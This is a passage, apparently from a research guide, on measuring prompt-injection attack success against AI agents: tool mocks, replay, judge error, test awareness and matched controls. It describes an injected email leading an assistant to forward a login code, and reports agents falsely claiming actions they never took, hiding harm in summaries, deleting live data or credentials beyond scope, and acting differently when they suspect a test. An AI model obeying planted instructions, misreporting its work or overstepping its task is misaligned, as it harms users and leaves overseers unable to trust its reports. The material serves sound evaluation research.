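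Real tools also change or disappear. The benchmark ToolBench tested agents on many public APIs, the interfaces through which programs use online services. When Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) called those APIs again for *StableToolBench*, only 44.4% of the calls worked. They also repeated some of the original experiments with the same model versions and got lower scores.

### Four kinds of substitute

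Software engineers call any stand-in for a real component a test double. A stub returns prepared answers, while a fake is a simplified but working version, such as a database kept in memory. A spy also records the calls it receives, so a tester can see whether the agent tried to send a login code, for example. Some engineers reserve "mock" for a double that checks whether the expected calls arrive, but in work on agents the word often covers all of these.

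| Substitute | In the email example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed responses (a stub) | The mail tool returns the same three messages whatever the assistant asks for, and confirms every message it sends | A search for invoices also returns the planted message, so the assistant sees the attack more often than it would in practice |
| Recorded traffic | The team saves the calls and responses from one run on a real test account and plays them back | The assistant opens a message that it didn't open in the recorded run |
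| Stateful simulator (a fake) | A small program keeps a mailbox, and anything the assistant sends appears in the sent folder | The program lacks a rule of the real service, such as a block on suspicious recipients |
| Tool imitated by a language model | A second model reads the tool's description and the assistant's call, then writes a plausible response | The second model lists a message and later invents different contents for it, or leaves out the planted text |

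AgentDojo's environments are stateful simulators, and the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena used both prepared and generated responses. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) describes a more recent simulator for safety tests, whose tools update data in memory and never contact real services or run system commands.

Stateful simulators usually take a lot of manual work, as *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) points out. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) automated much of this work for applications such as Lark, a workplace messaging and calendar service. They called the real tools through test accounts, using valid and deliberately invalid inputs, and saved the responses. A language model then wrote a program for each tool that reproduces those responses, including the error messages, and updates the stored data. Because the model writes the program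 in advance, it can't invent anything during a run, but if it misunderstood the real tool, every run will contain the same mistake.

A substitute also needs the real tool's description, because the agent reads it when deciding what to call. Huo and colleagues want reusable test doubles that reproduce both the tool's responses and the description's influence on the agent's reasoning. If the real mail tool's description warns against sending codes to strangers and the mock's doesn't, the two could produce different attack success rates even with identical inboxes.

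### Playing back a recorded run

Chronicle (Chawla and Koul, 2026) turns recorded agent failures into tests. It saves the input and output each time an agent calls its model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. A full replay returns every saved output, so the run repeats exactly without calling a model. In "cut-point replay", the developer chooses some of these points to run live with new code, and Chronicle returns the saved outputs for the rest.

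One of their six example incidents involves an agent that emailed too wide an audience. The fix is a list of permitted recipients, and the test works as follows:

1. Chronicle returns the model's recorded decision to send the email, with the original recipients.
2. The new version of the mail tool runs live and either sends the message or refuses.
3. The test checks whether the tool refused.

If Chronicle replayed the tool's response too, the recorded email would go out in every test, whether or not the developer had fixed the code. Tests that ran the tool live failed the faulty code and passed the fixed code in all six incidents, while tests that replayed everything failed both.

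Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the fixed tools to see which changes the tests would detect. The tests caught every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. But they could not detect 110 of the changes with these recordings, because each recording contains only one input. A red team that replays a single attack could likewise approve a filter that blocks one outside address but allows others.

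The six agents used simulated models that always gave the same output, so the experiment shows that the replay mechanism works but not how it performs with a live model. Cut-point replay also can't measure an attack success rate if the model's decision comes from the recording. It can show that a new check would have stopped a particular email, but not how often the assistant would try to send it. A team has to run the model live to measure that, and a live model may not follow the recording.

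### Calls that nobody recorded

Suppose the recording starts with a request for unread mail, but on the next run the assistant searches for "today" instead. The playback system has no recorded response for this call, so it can stop, return the response to a similar call, or generate a new one.

Chronicle stops with an error if the agent makes a replayed call more or fewer times than in the recording, but it doesn't detect reordered calls if the counts match. The system in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) also saves the order of events and how they depend on one another.

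Stopping a run when it leaves the recording avoids false responses but loses runs, and the lost runs aren't a random sample. Suppose 8 of team B's 20 runs leave the recording and the attack succeeds in 4 of the other 12. The 33% success rate describes only runs that followed the recorded path. If all 20 had finished, the attack might have succeeded in between 4 (20%) and 12 (60%) of them. If the recording came from a successful attack, 33% may well be too high, because the remaining runs resemble that attack.

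Using the closest recorded response works if the assistant has only reworded a search. But this might also return the first page of the inbox when the assistant asks for the second, or confirm a message to an address that the real service would have rejected.

StableToolBench, which its developers released in 2024 to replace ToolBench's unreliable tools, combines playback with generation:

1. It looks for a saved response to the same call with the same inputs.
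2. If there is none, it tries the real API.
3. If the API doesn't work, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response from the documentation and up to five real examples.
4. It saves the new response for later runs.

A red team would have to skip the second step for any tool that acts on the world, or the agent could send a real email. Saving generated responses makes later runs more alike, but it also preserves the model's mistakes. The system identifies a saved response by the tool and its inputs, not by what happened earlier in the run, so an inbox would look the same before and after the agent deleted a message. This hardly matters for a weather lookup, but it could change whether an email attack succeeds.

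Recordings also cover new agents less well. In StableToolBench, agents whose earlier runs had helped fill the store of recorded responses found about 97% of the responses they needed there. Agents built on newer models found between 76% and 91%. If misses were independent, an agent making ten calls would have a 74% chance of finding every response at the 97% rate, but a 6% chance at 76%.

### How realistic are generated tools?

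ToolEmu, an early safety test, used GPT-4 to imitate 311 tools and had 144 test cases. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) report in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that ToolEmu took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for real sandboxes (isolated environments where tools actually run). Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu flagged to be real-world risks.

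Reviewers rejected 31.2% of the flagged failures, so a red team using a similar system should expect to discard a substantial share of its findings. Li and colleagues call this figure a false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of safe runs that a test wrongly flags. The figure also doesn't measure how many real failures the imitation hid.

StableToolBench reports that people comparing real and generated responses from 70 APIs could not reliably tell them apart. In a separate check, a reviewer found that 45 of 50 generated responses reasonably followed the documentation. These results suggest that the generated responses look plausible, but an agent may still behave differently with them than with real ones.

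In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, the successor to StableToolBench, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to imitate tools, using responses from more than 7,000 real APIs. They then ran agents on 158 tasks with the real tools, with the trained imitator, and with GPT-4o as the imitator. The agents' scores with the trained imitator were close to their scores with the real tools, but their scores with GPT-4o as the imitator were much lower.

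GPT-4o was especially poor at imitating failed calls. On failed calls to APIs that the trained model had not seen, the trained model's responses scored 89.9 out of 100 for text similarity to the real ones, while GPT-4o's scored 10.7. If a simulated mail tool accepts a call that the real service would reject, a failed attack can be recorded as a success. The 158-task comparison left out tasks whose real tools were unavailable, so it doesn't show how well the trained model reproduces outages.

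Developers now use generated tools to train agents as well as to test them. *CM2* (2026) mentions a 1.5-billion-parameter model that imitates more than 20,000 tools. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests such imitators instead of agents. It gives a model the current state of an environment and an action, and the model must predict the new state and the tool's response. In the email example, this could show whether the model's predictions still treat a message as deleted after the assistant deletes it.

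### Removing the behaviour along with the variation

A mock can suppress the behaviour that a team wants to study. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI had a new model write the next response in real ChatGPT conversations to predict how often it would misbehave after release. One misbehaviour was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2.

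Most of that error came from differences between the test environment and the real service, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect match, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers mainly suspect their method of sampling responses, which they have since changed, but poorly imitated tools can cause the same kind of error.

Williams and colleagues then tried to simulate tools more realistically for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using about 120,000 sessions from the company's staff. They gave the model simulating the tools the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past responses from similar tools, and read-only access to network services. The original session also let the model reproduce temporary faults. They say unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so a mock that always works may make an agent look safer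 than it is.

To measure the improvement, they asked another model to identify the real session in pairs of real and simulated ones. Without the extra information, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. They had tuned the simulator against this model, so a different one might spot the simulated sessions more often. But when GPT-5.4 reran its own sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in the real sessions.

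More realistic tests can raise or lower the measured rate of unsafe behaviour. Li and colleagues argue that more realistic benchmarks find more of it. They cite ToolEmu, where even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time, and compare it with a benchmark that runs real tools in containers. Agents in that benchmark behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks that gave them an opportunity to do so. The benchmarks' tasks differ too much for this comparison to isolate the effect of realism. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites an opposite result from Gram, a system for testing Gemini agents, in which more realistic environments and fewer prompts to misbehave cut the measured rate of sabotage to almost zero.

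### When the model recognises the test

Poorly simulated tools can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used Petri, a program in which one language model plays the users and tools for another. Petri sometimes created suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake responses, so they built a closer copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gave it ordinary tasks taken from their colleagues' work. When they showed models a real session and a simulated one, most did no better than chance at identifying the test, and the best was right 62% of the time.

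With the better tools, the models still recognised scenarios designed to tempt them into sabotage. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. A better mail tool can reduce the first kind, but a crude planted message may look like a test in any inbox. The test may still be valid, because the same message might arouse the same suspicion in real use.

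Some current models are much more likely to suspect that their tools are simulated. After the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios and read their reasoning. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the others in less than 10%. Astra also tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs. Because Astra usually believed the scenario wasn't real, that figure may not predict its behavior on the real internet.

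A model's belief that it is in a simulation doesn't excuse a harmful action. In the July incident, Mythos 5 stated that the people it was attacking were simulated, but they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its environment is simulated.

Evidence is mixed on how recognising a test changes behaviour. In a test with simulated robots, *SayDo* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the other hazardous episodes. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. This correlation may not be causal, because more obvious hazards might both arouse suspicion and be easier to avoid. *SayDo* reports no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model poured a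 liquid after deciding that the test probably called for it.

Experiments that change the model's reasoning provide stronger evidence, but their results also conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. Another experiment found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. In the email attack, an assistant that thinks the stranger's address is fake may see no harm in sending the code, or it may refuse because it expects someone to grade it.

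Reading a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test is useful but inconclusive. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in ordinary use, and treats a large gap as a sign that the tests look artificial. It warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

### How to check a mock

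The most direct check is to make the same calls to the mock and the live tool. For the email assistant, a team could load the same messages into the mock and a real test account, then list, search, open, delete and send in the same order in both. It should compare which messages come back, in what order, and whether each tool truncates long ones. Some calls should be invalid, since generated tools imitate failures badly, and some should repeat an earlier request after the mailbox has changed. The wording of a confirmation matters less than whether the real service would have sent the message.

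Matching responses don't guarantee matching behaviour, so the team should also repeat a sample of its findings in a safe live environment. It could use accounts it owns, an invented login code and a recipient address it controls, and block all other outbound access. UK AISI's incident shows why the team shouldn't rely on the model to follow the rules.

The sample should include attacks that failed against the mock, because a team that repeats only the successes will miss attacks that the mock suppressed. Each scenario also needs several live runs, since a single failure may be due to chance.

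A team can also compare whole trajectories. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a judge compares simulated continuations of real sessions with other real sessions and says which look more realistic. A third of the comparison sessions contain misbehaviour, so the judge can't identify a simulation from misbehaviour alone. The judge also rates the original sessions, to check whether the simulated part made them less convincing.

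These checks are no longer valid once the real tool changes. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) notes that frequent interface changes often make real tools unusable in benchmarks. A mock of such a tool would keep working, so a team might not notice that it was outdated. The team can guard against this by rerunning the comparison calls on a schedule and whenever the provider announces a new version.

If a language model simulates the tool, an update to that model can change the results too. In StableToolBench, one agent's score ranged from 73.2% to 77.3% across two versions of GPT-4 Turbo and two temperatures. Its developers consider such differences acceptable given the noise in their scoring, but warn that a larger upgrade could have a larger effect.

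## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A team can use a state check, a judge, or both to decide which runs count as successful attacks. A state check is code that examines the environment's final state or the agent's tool calls. A judge is a person or language model that reads the agent's output and gives a verdict. For the email assistant, a state check might search the sent folder for a message to the attacker's address that contains the login code. A judge might read the assistant's summary and decide whether the assistant gave the code away.

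### Where the two methods disagree

| What the assistant did | State check for the exact code in the sent folder | Judge reading only the final message |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to have forwarded the code but never called the mail tool | Failure | Success |
| Forwarded an old code instead of the current one | Failure | Success, if the message mentions forwarding a code |
| Saved a draft to the stranger but didn't send it | Failure | Depends on how the assistant describes the draft |
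| Sent the code and left it out of the summary | Success | Failure |
| Sent the code with its digits spelled out as words | Failure | Success, if the message mentions it |

Agents do make false claims like the one in the first row. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a Gmail clean-up in which Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), some agents claimed to have sent messages or uploaded files although their trajectories contained no matching tool calls.

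A judge that reads only the final message can also miss harm. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models tools that could reach sensitive records, used jailbreaks to ask for forbidden data, and scored the final text and the tool calls separately. Even when the instructions told the models to check that each call was authorised, they refused in the text but attempted a forbidden call in 219 of about 4,500 runs. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs it ended with a refusal. The requests came from the user, not from planted text, so these rates may not apply to indirect prompt injection.

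A person who read only the final message would make the same mistakes, so the evidence a judge sees matters more than whether the judge is human. *COPEX* (2026) instructs its model judge to treat the record of tool calls as authoritative, even if the agent's answer objects to the attack. It also instructs the judge to give the agent the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases, which could lower the measured success rate.

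The old code and the unsent draft raise a different problem, because a team could know exactly what happened and still disagree about whether to count it as a success. An expired code won't let an attacker log in, but the developer would still want to know that the assistant obeyed a stranger and sent out what it took for a secret. The team can record several outcomes for each run, such as whether the assistant drafted the message, tried to send it, and delivered the right code. It should decide before the runs which of these counts towards the attack success rate.

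### State checks make mistakes too

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared state checks and a model judge with human verdicts on 120 ordinary desktop tasks. The state checks matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, while the model judge, which read the agent's actions and looked at screenshots, matched it on 95. The judge could miss details such as two words typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two.

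The state checks did that well only after repairs. On 450 easier tasks, Wei and colleagues found 76 cases in which the checking code was wrong, and an automated procedure fixed 68 of them. On the 120 tasks, these repairs raised the checks' agreement with people from about 85% to 94%. Before the repairs, the checks were only slightly better than the model judge, which agreed with people 79% of the time.

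Checks can also raise false alarms. When Cartagena and Teixeira ran legitimate requests, their code flagged a forbidden call in 3.8% of runs overall, in none with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 14.2% with DeepSeek V3.2. In one run, a user asked DeepSeek to verify a single setting, and it also read the entire configuration.

A team should therefore test its check on runs whose outcome it already knows. AgentDojo makes this easier because it also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains. If the agent completes the task but the check records a failure, the check is broken.

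Some harms are hard to check with code, such as an email that misleads its recipient. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) uses both code and a model judge to score tests in which text is planted to corrupt the agent's current task, for example by raising a refund from $899.99 to $1,074.99. Code checks the amount. If the harm lies in free text, code extracts the relevant field and the judge answers one yes-or-no question about it, without access to the rest of the trajectory. People who reviewed a sample agreed with 97.2% of the resulting scores.

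*MobileWorldSafety* (2026) also starts with a state check and sends only the unclear runs to a model judge. A human expert agreed with the judge on 70 of 76 such runs. Most disagreements were about whether the agent had read the planted content before it stopped.

### How judge errors change the measured rate

Two error rates determine how a judge distorts an attack success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Both kinds of run contribute to the observed rate:

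observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose an attack works in 2% of runs, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. In 1,000 runs, the judge correctly labels 18 of the 20 real successes, but also labels 49 of the 980 failures as successes. The observed success rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and 49 of the 67 counted successes are false.

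The same judge does much less damage when attacks succeed more often:

| True rate | Observed rate | Share of counted successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 100% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 73% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 51% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 11% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 1% |

If team A's true success rate were 30%, the rate measured with this judge would be about the same, because the successes it misses and the failures it counts as successes nearly cancel out. But if team B's true rate were 5%, the measured rate would be almost double that.

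To invert the equation, a team first rewrites the right-hand side as FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this is (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 2%. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that it becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close, because any error in the numerator is then divided by a small number.

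Even a good judge's errors are hard to correct for when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose the team labels 100 failed attacks by hand and finds that the judge wrongly counted five as successes. The 95% interval for the FPR runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. Across that range, the corrected success rate could be anywhere from almost 6% to below zero, which is impossible. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty, but the interval will be wide.

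It would be easier to read all 67 flagged runs. That would remove the 49 false successes and leave 18 real ones, a success rate of 1.8%, which is already close to the true rate. Reading a random sample of the unflagged runs would then help to roughly estimate how many successes the judge missed.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that false positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. If an attack never works and the judge's errors are independent, an FPR of 5% produces at least one false success in 25 attempts about 72% of the time.

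Automated judges of harmful text can be much worse than the one in this example. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers reviewed 6,642 responses from attacks on four chat models, all of which one automated judge had flagged as harmful. They considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other automated judges did little better than chance on average. The judges would probably do better on a full set of outputs, because the sample excluded responses that the first judge had passed as safe, many of which were plain refusals. For some types of request, the judges were almost unanimous but wrong, so a vote among several judges is not a reliable fix.

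### Changing only the judge

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much a success rate depends on the judge by scoring the same replies to the same attacks in different ways. They used Garak, an open-source program that sends known attacks to a language model and scores its replies. They tested 25 categories of attack on three chat models and repeated each test three times, which produced about 23,000 replies.

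Garak's own evaluators, most of which search for fixed words or patterns, scored every reply, and Grok-4.1 scored them again as a judge. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six categories. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories. Garak's evaluators are code that searches the model's text rather than the state of an environment, so their errors are not evidence against state checks.

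Two methods can disagree often and still produce similar success rates, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Erez and colleagues report that the rate could move by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the evaluator. They calculated this from how often the Grok judge disagreed with a third evaluator, GPT-5.2, so it is closer to an upper limit on the shift than to an observed shift.

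Their remedy has two stages:

1. Score the same replies with two evaluators, and flag every category in which they disagree on more than 5%.
2. Have an independent verifier, here GPT-5.2, rescore the flagged categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. Replace the original evaluator only where the alternative agrees better with the verifier.

In the flagged categories, the Grok judge agreed with the verifier 89% of the time, and Garak's evaluators agreed 72% of the time. But Garak's evaluators did better in four of the 22 categories, and overall agreement was highest when Erez and colleagues replaced only 17 evaluators. Replacing all of them added only $5.25 to the cost of a scan. A majority vote among three model judges did slightly worse than Grok alone.

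These percentages, which the paper calls accuracy, measure agreement with another language model. One of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. In ten of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 had counted a failed attack as a success.

### Asking the same judge ten times

A model judge can also give different verdicts on the same reply, because it samples its output. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied this with four jailbreak attacks on five open-weight chat models. Their judges were two sizes of Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or harmful.

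Researchers usually count an attack as successful after one harmful verdict from the judge. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts out of ten, measured success fell by 12 to 24 percentage points across the 11 combinations of attack, model and judge they compared. It fell from 96% to 80% for PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt. The drop vanished when the judge ran at temperature 0, so they attribute all of it to randomness in the judge.

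If the judge labels a borderline reply harmful half the time, a single verdict will count it as a success half the time, but ten verdicts will almost never all be harmful. Requiring ten harmful verdicts also discards real successes. A harmful reply that the judge labels correctly 90% of the time passes all ten checks only 35% of the time. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 doesn't make it accurate, since it may repeat the same wrong verdict.

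The ten verdicts also seem to be about one stored reply, because new replies would probably have varied even with a deterministic judge. The verdicts therefore don't show that the attack would work ten times in a row, and testing that would require ten new runs.

The size of the drop is also uncertain, because Monteuuis and colleagues mention a set of ten prompts in their results but 1,000 in their appendix. With ten prompts, one changed verdict can move the rate by ten percentage points. Requiring more harmful verdicts can never raise the rate, so its fall in every combination is less informative than it looks. They also tested only chat models without tools, so there was no sent folder to inspect.

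Their advice about the target model's temperature is harder to accept. Changing it moved the success rate by up to 18 points, but they conclude that researchers don't need to report it, because the shifts had no consistent direction and didn't change the ranking of the attacks. That may be enough for someone who only wants a ranking, but a team trying to reproduce a particular rate needs to know the temperature. An 18-point shift is as large as many of the drops behind the recommendation to report the number of verdicts.

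### Scoring runs so that others can check them

If the harm leaves a trace in the environment or the tool calls, a state check should determine whether the attack succeeded. A judge can assess what the check can't, such as whether the assistant concealed the action from the user. The judge should get the relevant tool calls and a narrow question.

The team should freeze the judge's set-up before scoring and give it a version number. The set-up includes the model version, instructions, temperature, number of verdicts per run and rule for combining them. Some hosted models no longer accept a temperature setting, so a team that wants repeatable verdicts may need a judge with downloadable weights. Otherwise, it can ask for several verdicts on each run and report how often they differ.

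People should also label a sample of runs by hand for each target model, because a judge's error rates can depend on the target model. When Fiedler had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions, the difference between its TPR and FPR was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. These differences in error rates can also distort comparisons between systems. Beyer and colleagues compared two judges on more than five million replies and found that the attack success rates they measured differed by up to 24 points for some models and 25 for some attacks. They recommend checking about 100 examples by hand for any new attack or defence. For a rare attack, the sample should include every run the judge flagged.

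Finally, the team should store each run's trajectory and final state with its verdict. Teams A and B could then apply each other's scoring rule to their own 20 runs and find out how much of the gap between six successes and one comes from scoring.

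## Testing whether the attack or hazard caused the harm

Both teams may agree that the assistant sent the login code to a stranger and still not know why. To test whether the planted message was the cause, a team needs runs without the message as well as repeats of the attack, because the assistant might send the code either way.

### Harm with no attacker

Coding agents can cause harm without being attacked. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents harmless requests, such as tidying a directory of five files. Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five, including the only copy of a set of production credentials. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recorded such out-of-scope actions in 19.51% of 10,000 runs without an attack. Its scenarios were designed to bring out this behaviour, so the figure isn't a rate for everyday use. But a red team that planted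 text in the same tasks could easily have mistaken this harm for an effect of its attack.

A no-attack baseline matters most when the attacker wants something the model might do anyway, such as approving bad code. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared results on the same tasks with and without planted text. When the goal was to get a code change approved, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small older model, approved 34% of changes under the simplest attack and 13% with no attack. When the goal was to put the attacker's link into an email summary, the rates were 21% and 0%, since a model can hardly include a link it has never seen.

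*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) similarly criticises research on AI scheming, in which models appear to pursue hidden aims. It argues that many of these studies describe striking behaviour without comparing it to a control condition, so readers can't tell how often the behaviour would occur by chance.

### Two controls for the email attack

A no-attack baseline is the harm rate in the same scenario without the attack. In the email example, team A would delete the planted message and run the assistant another 20 times. This control is easy to build, but it removes several things at once, including the outside address, and the assistant can't send anything to an address it doesn't know.

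A matched control removes only the suspected cause, so team A would keep the stranger's message and change what it asks for.

| Inbox | What stays the same | What a difference in harm would show |
|---|---|---|
| No-attack baseline | The login code, the other mail and the user's request | Something about the stranger's message matters |
| Matched control | All of that, plus a message of the same length from the same sender, in the same place, with the same outside address but a harmless announcement | The request to forward the code matters |

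*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) uses both kinds of comparison to test detectors of planted instructions. Each attacked run has a clean twin, and a harmless look-alike message copies the attack's greeting, formatting and signature. A detector that also flags the look-alike has reacted to those features. To check the pairing, the researchers replayed the clean runs' tool calls with the planted text put back. In 85–89% of pairs, the result matched the attacked prompt token for token.

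Small unintended differences can ruin a control. Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code prompts that were identical except for a block stating what the user had authorised. The agent overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the block and 17.1% without it. If team A's control also contained a reminder about what the assistant may do, the experiment could measure the effect of the reminder rather than that of the attack.

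Team A can use Fisher's exact test to check whether chance could explain the difference. The test takes the total number of harmful runs as given and calculates how often chance alone would put at least as many of them in the attack group as team A observed. If team A saw harm in 6 of 20 attack runs and none of 20 control runs, that probability would be about 1%. If 3 control runs were also harmful, it would be 23%, and team A couldn't confidently attribute the harm to the message.

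### Turning incident reports into experiments

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) applied matched controls to incidents from the news. Its system, ROGUE-AI, uses language-model agents to collect reports, check them and rebuild the incidents offline. The system gathered 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026 and compared them with the most detailed sources available. The comparison led to 76 records being corrected and showed that two conflicted with their sources. One headline had blamed an AI agent for deleting a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

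ROGUE-AI treats each report as a causal claim, one of the four kinds of claim that a finding can contain. The claim has five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard in that environment, an action by the agent and the resulting harm. For a model *M*, the effect of the hazard *H* on the harm *h* is

τ_M = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)]

Here "do" means the experimenter adds the hazard (*H*) or removes it (¬*H*), rather than just observing where it occurs. If τ_M is above zero, the hazard makes the harm more likely with that model.

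The running example is an incident from July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. In ROGUE-AI's version, a user reports a broken search function in a demo application, and the agent works under a declared code freeze. The application's tests delete and recreate a table of executives. In the incident condition, they do this in the production database, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. In the matched control, the tests use a temporary database, so the agent can take the same action for the same reason without deleting live data.

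A replication has to meet five validity conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | How ROGUE-AI checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some way of acting causes the harm in the incident condition | A scripted reckless agent sets off the state check |
| Harm needs the hazard | No way of acting causes the harm in the control | Reckless runs of the control end without harm |
| Minimal difference | The two environments differ only in the hazard | Code compares their files, tools and prompts |
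| Natural path | An agent doing the task normally meets the hazard, with no more pressure than the report describes | A model from another vendor walks through the task |
| Fidelity to the report | Every element comes from the report or a primary source, and neutral defaults fill the gaps | A card links each element to a sentence in the report, and builds with an added rule or hint fail |

If a build meets the first three conditions, the difference between its two harm rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in that build. The other two conditions determine whether the build tests the claim in the report or a different one.

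After each run, a state check determines whether the harm occurred, for example by looking at whether the rows are still in the database. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final messages left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs. Fisher's test then compares how often harm occurred in the two conditions, with a correction for testing many replications at once. A replication is "supported" if the corrected *p*-value is below 0.05, "suggestive" if harm occurred in the incident condition but the corrected *p*-value is not below 0.05, and "not reproduced" if no incident run caused harm.

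### What the replications found

ROGUE-AI built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek each ran three times in every condition. Depending on the model, they caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident runs and at most 1% of control runs. Of the 108 replications, 32 were supported, 23 were suggestive, 51 were not reproduced, and two caused harm but had no control.

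With so few runs, a real effect could easily fall short of "supported". Four harmful runs out of 15, against none in 15 control runs, only just pass Fisher's test before the correction. Wang and colleagues therefore ran 15 of the replications another 30 times with GPT-5.6-luna. The same replications caused harm as before, and no others did. All 600 control runs were harmless. The rates of harm were less stable. For example, a replication about unapproved wiki edits went from 1 harmful run in 3 to 12 in 30.

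In the Replit replication, the shared database was dangerous with some current models but apparently not with others, so the effect has to be measured for each model. Across the five models, about half of the incident runs wiped the live records, and none of the 15 control runs did. But GPT-5.6-luna never wiped them, even in 60 repeated runs.

Another experiment used a control to test a defence. On replications that the models had repeated most often, a warning after each tool output named the hazard and its consequence. Harm fell to 1 in 40 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 62% or less for the others. A second version added a neutral note of equal length, to check whether any added text would have the same effect by interrupting the agent. Harm stayed between 83% and 98%, so the warning's content probably caused the reduction.

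A harmful run can also have several causes. ROGUE-AI returned to the first harmful step in 208 runs and let the same model choose again after a single edit, such as removing the attacker's text or the user's request for the step. At least one edit removed the harm in 118 runs, including 62 where two or more edits each did so separately. If an email attack works only because the user also asked the assistant to act on every message, removing either the email or that request would stop it. A matched control that changes only the planted message can't show the role of the user's request.

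Of 72 incidents that did harm outside a test or demonstration, 62 had no attacker. In the replications, cases without an attacker caused more harm than prompt injections for all five models, but the gap was small for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (29% versus 28%).

### Repairing a replication until it works

The paper's headline result is that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 96 of 108 replications (89%). Of those 96, only 57 caused harm in the main runs. Another 23 did so with older or weaker models, which suggests that current models no longer make those mistakes. The remaining 16 needed repairs.

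When a replication fails, agents read the transcripts and judge whether the model avoided the harm or the build prevented it. If the build prevented it, a builder may only remove something the report doesn't mention, give the agent more turns, or restore a detail the report states. The control gets the same change. This process repeats until a model causes the harm or no permitted change is left.

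This procedure could artificially produce the expected result, because it repairs failures and stops at the first success. A single harmful run is enough to count. If a build caused harm in 5% of runs, 15 runs would have a 54% chance of including at least one harmful run, and another 15 runs of the same build would raise that chance to 79%.

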